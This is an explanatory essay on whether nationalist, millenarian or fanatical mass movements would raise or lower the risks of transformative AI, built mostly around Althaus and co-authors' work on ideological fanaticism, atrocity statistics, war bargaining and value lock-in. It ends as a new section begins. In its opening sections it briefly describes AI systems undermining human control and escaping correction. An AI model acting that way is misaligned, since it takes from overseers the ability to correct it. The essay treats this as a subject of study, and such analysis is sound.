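# Would mass ideological movements raise or lower the risks of transformative AI?

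## What the question asks

Very powerful AI might be built by a commercial laboratory in a quiet decade, or by a crash programme in a country gripped by nationalism, convinced that the present world is about to end, or fighting a war for its survival. People disagree about whether AI built in such a country would be more or less dangerous, and nobody has measured the difference. They argue from old wars, weapons projects, formal models and the politics of the past two years. They often talk past each other because "AI risk" and "ideology" each cover several things.

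### Transformative AI and three dangers

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that changes the world on that scale. It could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that occupied most full-time workers in 2016. Or it could itself drive a change on that scale, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon. So a government could have transformative AI without having artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, let alone superintelligence,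 which would far exceed them. The threshold is still very high. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or either world war did.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that people did not choose and can no longer correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require systems that can undermine human control, that tend to do so, and that people deploy where they have the opportunity. A political movement would most plainly affect deployment. The report distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for decisions until they no longer exercise control themselves. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some think human extinction is plausible,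 while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, finds such scenarios only weakly plausible but favours continued monitoring. If the review is right, movements could affect the overall risk mainly through the other two dangers, misuse and war.

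Deliberate misuse doesn't require AI to malfunction. Engineers call an AI intent-aligned if it does what its operator wants, whatever that is. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, points out that an AI aligned with Stalin would be unlikely to produce a utopia. The worst outcome of misuse is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent because its holders control technology that nobody can overcome. Progress against loss of control can increase the danger of misuse, because the better engineers get at making AI obey, the more depends on who gives the orders.

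War between great powers is the oldest of the three dangers, and AI could make it more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how. Governments short of time in a crisis might hand nuclear decisions to machines. Inspectors cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so two sides might both expect to win. Each might also fear that the other is about to leap ahead. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so all of them arm. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could get past every countermeasure and disarm a nuclear power. Rendall and co-authors answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quick to strike. They also list being overtaken by a rival as a separate danger. It is one for the state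 that falls behind, but the danger to everyone else depends on what the winner does next, which is a question of misuse.

The danger a person fears most can determine their answer before they look at any evidence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into a dominance doctrine (whoever builds advanced AI first will overpower everyone else), an extinction doctrine (humanity will lose control) and a replacement doctrine (AI will take over much human work without overturning the world order). The dominance and extinction camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance but disagree on whether its builders could control it. Suppose a wave of patriotism speeds up the American laboratories. Someone who thinks the greatest risk of AI is a Chinese victory, a view that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025)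 quotes and rejects, would think this lowers the risk, while someone who expects loss of control would think it raises the risk.

### Movements, doctrines and regimes

A mass ideological movement is a large group of people who organise around a shared doctrine of how society must be, and who can influence or capture a state. This definition excludes sects with no political influence and passing public moods, but it includes movements that most readers would admire. Not every such movement is fanatical as Althaus and co-authors define the word, which requires a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means.

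Nationalism is the doctrine that the nation should govern itself and that its interests come before those of outsiders. Writing on AI uses the word more narrowly. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the investor Ian Hogarth used it for state policy, predicting that governments would fund domestic companies, block foreign takeovers and perhaps nationalise firms, and that the resulting arms race could bring AGI sooner. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, uses "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. Neither the policy nor this belief among executives and senators is a mass movement, though either could contribute to one.

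Millenarianism is the belief that the present order will soon end in a total transformation that saves the faithful. The Taiping rebels of nineteenth-century China followed a self-proclaimed messiah into a holy war to cleanse the world of demons, and more than twenty million people died. There are also secular versions, such as the Nazi promise of a Thousand-Year Reich. A nationalist can settle for a strong country in a world of other countries, but a millenarian expects that world to end soon.

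In total war, a state turns its whole economy, science and population to victory. This is a condition of a state rather than a doctrine, and a parliamentary democracy can enter it without any plan to remake humanity, as Britain did in the 1940s. But total war often occurs alongside nationalism or millenarianism, and Germany by 1943 had all three. Studying a German weapons project of that year alone is therefore not enough to establish whether the doctrine or the war shaped it.

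A movement's doctrine is also distinct from the type of regime it lives under. Althaus and co-authors place regimes on a scale from open to closed, taken from the political scientist Juan Linz. Liberal democracies have competitive elections and checks on power. Authoritarian states concentrate power but tolerate some private life. Totalitarian states add complete ideological control and mass mobilisation. Doctrine and regime type overlap heavily. Althaus and co-authors attribute 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors, and totalitarian regimes account for 138 million of them. But the overlap is not complete. They describe China's government as authoritarian but pragmatic and technocratic, and India as a democracy in which Hindu nationalism increasingly influences policy. The distinction matters for AI because doctrine affects what the holders of a powerful system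 want to do with it, while the regime affects whether anyone could stop them.

### Movements as a risk factor

Nobody proposes that nationalism as such would end civilisation. The claim is that it might act as a risk factor, something that raises the chance of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the book *The Precipice* (2020), took the idea over from public health. Smoking is not a disease, but researchers can ask how much disease would disappear if smoking did. Ord asks the same about great-power war. Ord's rough guess is a one-in-six chance this century of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and a world certain to avoid great-power war might shed as much as a tenth of that. The chance would fall from about 16.7 per cent to 15. These are one philosopher's judgements rather than measurements,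 but they show what kind of quantity is at stake. For movements it would be:

effect = P(catastrophe, if AI develops amid the movement) − P(catastrophe, if it develops without the movement)

A positive number means that the movement raises the risk, and a negative one means that it lowers it. The second term is easy to get wrong because a world without the movement still has rival states, companies in a hurry and ambitious leaders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent under ordinary rivalry and 12 per cent amid a nationalist upsurge. The upsurge then accounts for two percentage points, not twelve, even if nationalists are in charge when the catastrophe happens. Both terms also combine all three dangers, so a movement that makes war more likely and loss of control less likely could have a net effect near zero.

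### Four channels

A mass ideological movement could change the risks of transformative AI mainly by affecting four things: how hastily people build it, how well they know what they are doing, what they want it for, and whether anyone can stop them. Its effect on each could raise or lower the risks.

**Haste.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing actor as one that avoids any rule or restraint that might slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. Hostility could strengthen the urge to race. Formal models of races include hostility as enmity, meaning how bad a competitor thinks a rival's success would be compared with a shared disaster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements in which American officials and companies already argue against regulation in the language of beating China. War could add time pressure and scarcity. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict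 and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that states at war may deploy less controllable systems if safety measures reduce speed or capability. But armies also want weapons that behave predictably, so generals may refuse erratic systems and slow their deployment. Kempkey and co-authors leave open which pressure would be stronger. They study wars other than those between great powers, and they call the link to loss of control the most speculative part of their work.

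**Knowledge.** Movements that let doctrine overrule evidence lose knowledge and competence, a loss known here as the epistemic penalty. In AI this could happen through ideological capture, where doctrine or loyalty determines who does research, which findings are allowed or what a system may say. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a development campaign that put ideology ahead of evidence, led to one of the deadliest famines in history. An AI laboratory that put ideology first might release a system with faults that nobody dared to report. But incompetence can also prevent a movement from building a dangerous technology. Althaus and co-authors count the Nazi rejection of "Jewish physics" among the reasons Germany never built an atomic bomb. A regime can limit the penalty by creating a protected enclave, a field, usually military, that it exempts from doctrine because it needs results.

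A movement's effect on AI risk depends partly on its purpose. A state with Nazi racial doctrine would put obedient AI to terrible use. Martin Luther King's movement also had a radical doctrine and a mass following, but King sought coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence, so his movement seems unlikely to have wanted AI for conquest. It also matters what a movement treats as a sacred value, meaning something a person refuses to trade for any material gain. Treating a disputed territory as sacred makes compromise with a rival harder, while a movement that treats human control over machines as sacred will not give it up for any commercial offer.

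Mass movements that capture a state often dismantle the courts, elections and newspapers that might have restrained them, and an AI laboratory that answers only to such a state has no outside critics left. But people organised around a conviction can also act as a restraint. Hogarth recounts that in 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Those employees were not a mass movement, but a movement could put pressure on a company or a ministry in the same way.

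The channels can also have opposite effects on risk within a single case. A purge of scientists may delay a project by years and then leave it to people who understand it less.

### Who builds frontier AI

In late 2026 the most capable models come from private American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba close behind. The research group Epoch AI, using data to the end of 2025, found that Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The German broadcaster DW put the lag at a few months by the summer of 2026, despite American export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The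 American companies work under an elected government, led by President Donald Trump, that has promised to remove regulation to win the AI race. The Chinese companies work under an authoritarian one-party state that, Rendall and co-authors judge, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Neither country is in a total war. Althaus and co-authors class three governments as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, but these countries together produce about half a per cent of world output and have almost no prospect of catching up. So the practical question is mostly what would happen if a mass ideological movement took hold in the United States or China, or if the two countries went to war.

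### Three positions

Some argue that mass ideological movements raise the risk because they make the builders of AI more reckless, less responsive to evidence, more dangerous in their aims and harder to stop. Others argue that movements lower it, because doctrine damages the science and alliances that dangerous technology depends on, and because mass conviction may be one of the few forces strong enough to restrain governments and companies. Still others hold that movements change little, because rivalry between states, the pursuit of profit and the quality of institutions determine how AI develops.

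## The case that movements raise the risk

The fullest statement of this position is *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay by David Althaus and co-authors. They worry about fanatical movements rather than mass movements in general. They argue that fanatics make wars more likely, would use obedient AI to do terrible things, and could make the results permanent.

That case is mainly about war and misuse, with loss of control playing a small part. The authors come closest to addressing loss of control when they describe "differential intellectual regress", in which a regime maintains or even advances its technology while its judgement decays because it censors debate, replaces experts with loyalists and rewards conformity. That could leave an AI laboratory with capable systems and unreported faults, but the authors treat the idea briefly and offer little evidence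 for it. The rest of the essay does little to show whether a fanatical movement would make loss of control more or less likely.

### What counts as fanaticism

Under this definition, fanatics are certain because they believe they have found an authority that cannot err, whether a scripture, a party or a leader, and they regard doubt as wicked as well as mistaken. Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge had a similar slogan about their own organisation. Fanatics also divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and they tend to count more and more people as evil, as when the jihadist group ISIS murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. Finally, they are willing to use any means, including mass violence.

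All three traits have to be strong at once. Althaus and co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who thinks Nazi beliefs are only probably true and would drop them if the evidence turned against them. Such a person is less dangerous than an actual Nazi. So is someone who is certain of a doctrine but hates nobody, or someone full of hatred who would never act on it. Althaus and co-authors treat each trait as a matter of degree, and they don't think everyone in a fanatical movement is a fanatic. They think leaders such as Stalin and Mao had strongly narcissistic or psychopathic traits, while many followers were ordinary people looking for meaning, careerists, or people who were afraid.

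The authors guess that there are between 500 million and a billion fanatics, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity. They base this mostly on surveys about support for religious or political violence, many of them ten or twenty years old, and call the estimate highly uncertain. The total probably matters less than it seems to, because, as they stress, a doctrine with few adherents becomes very dangerous once those adherents control a state. They think only a small share of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members, perhaps 5 to 25 per cent, are true believers.

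The definition also limits the argument. It would exclude a wave of nationalism in the United States or China that lacked one of the three traits, and the authors' account of Hitler or Mao would apply to such a wave only by analogy. They would presumably expect a less fanatical movement to do less harm, but they can't test this because their data classify killings only as fanatical or non-fanatical.

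### Values before regimes

Most earlier writers on political catastrophe worried about totalitarianism or autocracy, which are types of regime. Althaus and co-authors prefer to start with what people want, for several reasons.

One reason to look at ideology and not only at types of regime is that the ideology came first. Hitler set out his racial theories and his enthusiasm for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before taking power, and Lenin was calling for a "bloody war of extermination" in 1906. They built totalitarian states because their aims required them. Someone who believes that a large part of humanity is evil can hardly give those people votes and fair trials. Another reason is that AI may change who can do great harm. In the past, one person or a small group could do little harm without a state. With a superintelligent, intent-aligned AI, they might not need a state, and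 there would then be no regime to classify.

The most abstract reason concerns the far future. Since 1800, deaths from infection and hunger have fallen enormously as people gained control over nature. If that continues, a growing share of the harm in the world will come from deliberate choices rather than accidents or natural causes. What happens in a civilisation that can do nearly anything depends on what its powerful members want.

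The argument from the order of events is weaker than it looks because it draws only on men who succeeded. Europe in the 1920s had many agitators with absolute convictions and violent plans, and most of them never came close to governing. Institutions were part of what stopped them, and the authors concede that turning a democracy into a totalitarian state is far harder than turning an autocracy into one. So values may explain what fanatics do with power, while the type of regime explains a good deal of whether they get it. The technological argument is better suited to AI, but it depends on a forecast that AI will become so capable that its owner can do without soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse an order.

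### Who did the killing since 1800

The historical part of the case is a count of atrocities. The paper lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in all. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 per cent. The paper judges that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which it splits into three entries. It attributes the other two mainly to greed, in King Leopold's Congo, and mainly to competition between great powers, in the First World War.

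They then took the events with more than 500,000 deaths, about 253 million deaths altogether, and sorted them in two ways.

| Sorted by | Category | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Fanatical actors | 174 million | 69% |
| Motive | Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Regime | Totalitarian | 153 million | 60% |
| Regime | Authoritarian | 76 million | 30% |
| Regime | Democratic | not given | under 3% |

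About 15 per cent of the deaths fall under neither motive. The rest of the regime count includes killings by groups that were not governments.

The result depends heavily on which deaths are counted. The authors include only deliberate mass killing, because they want evidence of what people intended. They therefore exclude the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. They include the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because they judge that Stalin deliberately made it worse. For the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt (another nineteenth-century war in China) and the Congo, they also count deaths from hunger and disease, because the records are seldom good enough to separate these from violent deaths. They think violence directly caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese wars. They say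 they are not historians and are uncertain about many of their classifications, but they are confident that fanaticism contributed to most deaths from mass violence in the period. Adjusting for world population would add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight to seven.

A reader objected that Althaus's method is circular, because anyone who selects deliberate killings will find people with murderous beliefs. Althaus replied that people also kill deliberately for land, money or personal power, as Leopold's agents did, so the result could have been different. That seems right. Althaus added that including the famines that had been left out would not change the result much.

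The count also starts from atrocities and identifies which ones involved fanatics, so it doesn't show how many fanatical movements went on to kill on this scale. Anyone estimating the danger from a new movement would need to know that. The count can also do little to separate the effects of doctrine from those of regime, because the two overlap so heavily. Only 36 million deaths by fanatics fall outside totalitarian states, and only 15 million deaths in totalitarian states fall outside the fanatical category. The table is therefore also consistent with the view that the concentration of power did the damage. Reclassifying a few wars could change either figure a great deal.

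The First World War makes the count hard to apply to AI. The authors class the war as non-fanatical but grant that fervent nationalism helped cause it, and fervent nationalism is also the kind of movement that looks most likely to take hold in the countries now leading in AI. The authors also exclude the Great Leap Forward, whose deaths they regard as the unintended result of delusional theories about farming. That makes the famine poor evidence about what Mao wanted, but it resembles the way a movement might lose control of an AI system more closely than any massacre does.

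### How fanaticism leads to war

War harms both sides, so in principle two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they dispute a territory worth 100, that each has an even chance of winning it, and that each would suffer losses of 20 in a war. Fighting is then worth 30 to either side (half of 100, minus 20), so any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than war. Althaus and co-authors list five reasons why such bargains fail, drawn mainly from Fearon and the economist Christopher Blattman, and argue that fanaticism worsens four of them.

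Overconfidence can rule out a peaceful deal. Suppose two sides are in dispute over something worth 100. If each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, each might expect to gain 60 after war losses, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. Fanatics are prone to overconfidence because they think God or history is on their side. In 2014 ISIS had tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of perhaps $2 billion, and it took on Iraqi, Kurdish and international forces backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military. The paper also cites Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Hitler's decision to fight most of the world at once. But overconfidence is also common among non-fanatics. Many Europeans expected a short war in 1914, and the paper classifies that war as non-fanatical.

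**Sacred values.** If one side refuses to trade the territory for anything, no division will satisfy both sides. The Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism, and the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest in Islam, stands on top of it. People who try to compromise over sacred land may be killed for it, as religious extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. Imperial Japan is a larger example. Its government treated surrender as unthinkable and fought on after losing its navy and air force, after the firebombing of its cities and after Hiroshima.

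But Japan did surrender after the second atomic bomb. People who would not trade a sacred value for anything should have kept fighting even then. So the example suggests that sacred values can make people endure horrifying losses before they accept peace, but not unlimited ones. The exception may be people who expect to go to paradise when they die. Interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest that many of them believe this literally, and the authors doubt that any threat can deter such people.

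**Leaders' unchecked interests.** Rulers who decide on war often do not suffer from it. A dictator who suffers none of the harm values fighting at 50 in the example, not 30. If this is true of both rulers, only an exactly equal division can keep the peace. Fanatics in power almost always set up an autocracy, so they tend to create this problem. They can also remove the usual restraint on rulers, the public's unwillingness to die. Tens of thousands of people from more than eighty countries travelled voluntarily to join ISIS. This effect depends heavily on the movement having mass support, because a doctrine held only by the rulers would leave the public's reluctance in place.

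The authors support this step with the finding that democracies very rarely fight each other, but add in a footnote that there is only weak evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general. For AI, the qualification matters more, because China is not a democracy and so has no democratic peace with the United States to lose. If a fanatical movement took power in the United States, this evidence would give more reason to fear for relations with Europe or Japan than with China.

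A bargain is worth little if the other side will use what it gains to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected further demands, and the two countries went to war. Althaus and co-authors argue that this problem is especially acute with fanatics, because people have trouble believing a fanatic who promises to help those he considers evil, even though they readily believe his threats to kill them.

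This is the weakest of the four steps, at least as the authors illustrate it. They point out that Hitler broke both the Munich agreement and his pact with Stalin. But people mistakenly trusted both promises at first. Much of Europe celebrated Munich, and Stalin relied on the pact for nearly two years. The cases show that fanatics break their word, and countries that have learnt this may indeed refuse to deal with them, but they learnt it only after Hitler had broken two agreements. Finland's fear is also easy to explain without fanaticism. Stalin had just imposed his demands on the Baltic states, and any expanding power with that record would have struggled to reassure a small neighbour.

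The fifth cause of war is uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve, which gives both sides reasons to bluff. The authors do not think fanaticism affects this uncertainty much.

The examples make it plausible that fanatical states are harder to live with peacefully. But they come from a handful of famous cases, so finding out how often each mechanism operates requires statistical studies of nationalism and war. For AI, the authors argue that war would intensify arms races, damage international cooperation and leave governments less able to make sensible decisions when they most need to.

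War can also produce new fanatics. In what they call a crude analysis, the authors find that more than 70 per cent of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or as a direct result of them. Desperate states also give away weapons. Nazi Germany shared rocket and jet designs with Japan as it began losing the war, and the authors suggest that the loser of a future contest over AI might give its systems to its remaining allies. A movement that is weak when a war begins could therefore be dangerous by the time it ends.

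### A survey about hell

Even if fanatics start wars, it is a separate question whether anyone would use advanced AI to make people suffer for the sake of it. The authors write that they at first found the idea extremely far-fetched. They then surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell does not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that, given the chance, the respondent would personally create a system to make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the world should have such a system. Respondents also answered separate questions about how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, with answers ranging from not at all to forever, and what proportion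 of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

A respondent was classed as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement (5 or higher out of 7), chose "Forever" on the question about duration, and put the deserving share of humanity at 1 per cent or more. On the statement about creating hell, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures for the other two statements were somewhat lower. More than half of all respondents thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever.

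These percentages describe only 1,084 people, about a third of those who took part. The authors dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, did not report answering with complete honesty or gave an impossible age. One question asked what share of people deserve extremely happy lives, and a later one asked what share deserve endless pain. The authors also dropped anyone whose answers to these two questions added up to more than 110 per cent. A stricter rule left 748 people, whose answers were similar but slightly less punitive.

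Keeping the careless respondents, who made up two thirds of the sample, would have made the results even more alarming. On the question about hell alone, between 51 and 57 per cent of respondents in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey agreed with the statement. In Pakistan the figure was 51 per cent, but only 25 per cent both agreed and chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all the conditions. Just 13 per cent of the Pakistani respondents passed the exclusion rules, and the authors call this their least reliable sample.

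The comparison between countries is the least reliable. With an average of about 180 people per country, chance alone could move a figure by several points. The respondents also came from different online panels, the British from Prolific and the Chinese, Turkish, Pakistani and Saudi ones from Positly. These panels attract different people. Among Americans, 39 per cent of those on Prolific were atheist or agnostic, against about 14 per cent on Positly. Some of the gap between Britain and China may therefore come from the difference between panels. Still, religion does not sort the countries neatly, since the British and Chinese respondents were both mostly atheist or agnostic but the two countries ended up in different groups.

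Hardly any of the respondents can have a considered policy on eternal torment. People who are paid per survey and read fast may treat a question about hell as a chance to condemn evil people, as the authors remark. The authors reply that psychological distance protects potential victims today, because people who endorse torment in a survey would usually recoil from inflicting it. With a sufficiently powerful AI, enacting a wish might be as quick and abstract as answering a survey. That is a reason to take idle preferences more seriously than usual, but it assumes that someone with such a preference would command such a system, and that no one else would be able to object.

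The survey is only weak evidence about movements. Agreement with the statement about hell correlated with several items that measured fanaticism, at between 0.26 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. People who think, for instance, that society should enforce their core beliefs without exception were more likely to want a hell, but many of them didn't want one and many other people did. Still, the survey suggests that a movement that favored extreme punishment could draw on a desire for it that some people already have.

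### Obedient AI and its operator

Solving intent alignment would make matters worse if the AI's operator were a fanatic, because a system that misinterpreted its orders might fail to carry them out. Althaus and co-authors think the worst possible futures may come from fanatics using AI that obeys them rather than from AI that escapes control.

In an earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus argued that fanatics are worse than ordinary selfish tyrants because they are harder to buy off. Selfish people cause suffering as a by-product of getting what they want. If the cheapest way to train AI systems turned out to be cruel to the systems, for example, altruists could pay a selfish owner to use a kinder and slightly less efficient method. An owner who thinks the suffering is morally good has much less reason to take the money. A reader objected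 that by-products can be terrible too, since factory farming gave people cheaper meat but caused moral harm that outweighed the benefit. Althaus agreed, and admitted to worrying about that kind of harm more than most people in the field do. On this point, then, fanatics differ from everyone else in degree.

AI could make a tyranny permanent. Past tyrannies have ended, but the authors observe that internal protest has never brought down the most fanatical ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance would make revolt even harder. Strong defences, including nuclear weapons, would discourage invasion, much as they protect North Korea now. And if advanced technology extended a dictator's life indefinitely, nobody would succeed him. Life extension is the most speculative of these possibilities and may be the most important,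 because it was after Mao's death that the Chinese Communist Party turned to what the authors call pragmatic technocracy, without a revolution or an invasion. But a regime might prevent such a change without an immortal leader if its AI systems went on enforcing his instructions after he died.

Fanatics would not have to conquer the world for any of this to happen. In January 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that transformative AI would leave several powers in place, rather than one, at 74 per cent. A fanatical state could be one of them, and the authors fear that it could do enormous harm within its own share.

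Althaus and co-authors doubt that an advanced AI would protect anyone from a fanatic by following Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that it pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished they were. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the truth sees nothing to gain from knowing more, and may wish to be more devout and less inclined to doubt. They cite Rabin's killer, Yigal Amir, who apparently acted in part to make the Torah's predictions come true, trying to change the world instead of his beliefs when the two conflicted. In a 2023 interview that *Two sources of human misalignment* quotes, Karnofsky likewise concluded that some people will want an AI that promotes their religion and never questions it, and would still want that if they were better informed.

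Discussing a similar case, Yudkowsky suggested that a terrorist group clever enough to build an aligned superintelligence would probably need enough intellectual humility to see that it should not simply give the machine its own commandments. The paper argues that the group could instead steal the technology, or adapt what others had built, without having that humility. The examples of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany support this, since both developed advanced weapons without becoming noticeably more open-minded.

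Their claim that fanatics are nearly incapable of change is less secure. Elsewhere in the essay they write that many fanatics can eventually reform, and they cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. That suggests an AI might weaken the convictions of a zealot who was willing to talk to it. But a ruler can refuse to talk, or order an AI that agrees with him, and the argument requires only one ruler who does so. The essay suggests encouraging believers to reflect by telling them that if their beliefs are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them.

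Another approach is to align AI with fixed principles instead of anyone's wishes. The authors think this is safer if sensible people choose the principles, but fanatics in charge would choose *Mein Kampf* or a holy book. The same difficulty affects proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what it values before making irreversible decisions. Proponents hope that people with different values could then compromise. Those who care about happiness and those who care about wisdom might agree on a society with plenty of both, but no such compromise exists between Nazis and Jews.

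The argument holds together reasonably well once a fanatic controls a very powerful AI, but it is harder to show how a fanatic would gain that control. According to the paper, the most fanatical regimes have no realistic prospect of catching up, and fanatics can be expected to lose on the whole, because dogma damages their science and intolerance drives away allies. The remaining routes are capture of a leading state, a coup with the help of AI, or theft. The paper notes that most fanatics who came to power, including Lenin and Mao, did so by coup or revolution, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of the routes is with AI. Without such estimates, the argument can establish that the outcome would be dreadful but not how much a movement adds to the overall risk.

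### Indonesia, instrumental reason and the Mongols

In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists. Western governments encouraged the purge and provided intelligence support. Critics of the essay ask how this fits a theory in which liberal democracy is the safeguard, since one of the governments that helped was the United States, a democracy that presented its cause as freedom.

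Althaus accepts that the United States bears substantial responsibility for Indonesia and other Cold War crimes, and attributes them to fanatical anti-communism. In his view, American officials saw a struggle between good and evil, dehumanised the enemy and thought that victory justified any means, and so betrayed liberal principles. Another reader pointed out that Marxists defend communism in the same way, by insisting that Stalin was not a real Marxist. Althaus replied that the CIA had to hide its operations from Congress and the public because they violated the system's rules, and that the government later declassified the documents. By contrast, he argued, a party that takes all power and abolishes every check is carrying out Leninist doctrine, and mass killing is a foreseeable result.

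The reply is a fair defence of liberal institutions, and attributing all the Indonesian deaths to American democracy would raise the democratic share of the total by less than half a percentage point. But if fanaticism could direct the foreign policy of the world's leading democracy for years, then elections and a free press protect people more slowly than the essay's figures suggest, and the correction came too late to save the victims. Declassifying documents decades afterwards would be little use against value lock-in. "Fanatical" could also become a label for whatever motive lay behind an atrocity, unless someone decides what counts as fanatical before looking at the deaths.

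A second, older objection comes from Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, of the group of German social theorists known as the Frankfurt School. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they argued that modern reason can shrink to "instrumental reason", which is good for finding efficient means but not for judging whether the ends are worth pursuing. Societies that thought themselves rational and advanced then organised murder like an industry. If they are right, people who competently pursue goals they haven't questioned are as much to be feared as people with fervent beliefs.

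Althaus considers this claim very influential but poorly supported. The Nazis despised the Enlightenment. They put the leader's intuition above evidence, burned books and replaced biology with racial pseudoscience. They ran their trains efficiently, but people had organised killing efficiently since antiquity. The critic who raised the point replied that Horkheimer and Adorno never thought the Nazis were faithful heirs of the Enlightenment, only that technical reason can become separated from moral reflection and that modern institutions may make this easier. Althaus agreed that the two can separate, which closely resembles differential intellectual regress, but rejected the claim about modern institutions.

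The two sides are therefore closer than they first seemed. The remaining disagreement about AI is whether the loosening requires a fanatic. A government department or a company could build dangerous systems with great skill and never seriously ask what they were for, even if nobody there believed strongly in anything. The essay offers little on that case, which may be the more common one.

The third objection is that conquerors don't need a doctrine. The early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions and killed on a vast scale, and European colonisers took land mainly because they wanted it and had better weapons. One reader compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. On this view, the real cause is an imbalance of power. Althaus and co-authors note that some scholars think Genghis Khan did have a religious motive, because he came to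 believe that heaven had granted him the world and treated anyone who disagreed as an enemy. They also argue that extreme imbalance can bring peace, as it did between about 1990 and 2015, when the United States had no equal. They think a conqueror without a doctrine would not want to torture people for ever and might be open to a bargain.

The atrocity count starts in 1800, roughly when mass ideologies began, which helps the authors' case more than they acknowledge. It excludes the Mongol conquests, most of the conquest of the Americas, and most of the deaths in the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people. Greed and conquest would almost certainly account for a larger share of a longer record, although the authors could answer that the recent past is a better guide to the next few decades.

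The disagreement matters for AI because the two sides have different priorities. If values are decisive, the priority is to keep powerful systems away from fanatics. The critic answers that nobody can guarantee that a benevolent ruler or machine will stay benevolent, so the priority should be to prevent anyone from gaining that much power. The authors reply that superintelligence could make the imbalance of power almost infinite whatever people prefer, and that everything would then depend on the values of whoever held that power.

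## The case that movements lower the risk

The view that mass movements lower the risk seems to have no statement as full as the opposing essay by Althaus and co-authors. It rests on three arguments from people who would mostly disagree about politics. The first is that doctrine ruins a movement's science and alliances, so a fanatical state is unlikely to build the most powerful AI first. The second is that a public which sees AI as a moral threat can impose limits that experts and companies never would. The third is that a mobilised state can make its AI companies merge, keep their secrets and take their time. A person can accept any of these without the others, but would find it hard to believe all three about the same country, because a government that has driven out its best scientists is unlikely to run a secure and careful national project.

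### Why fanatics will probably lose

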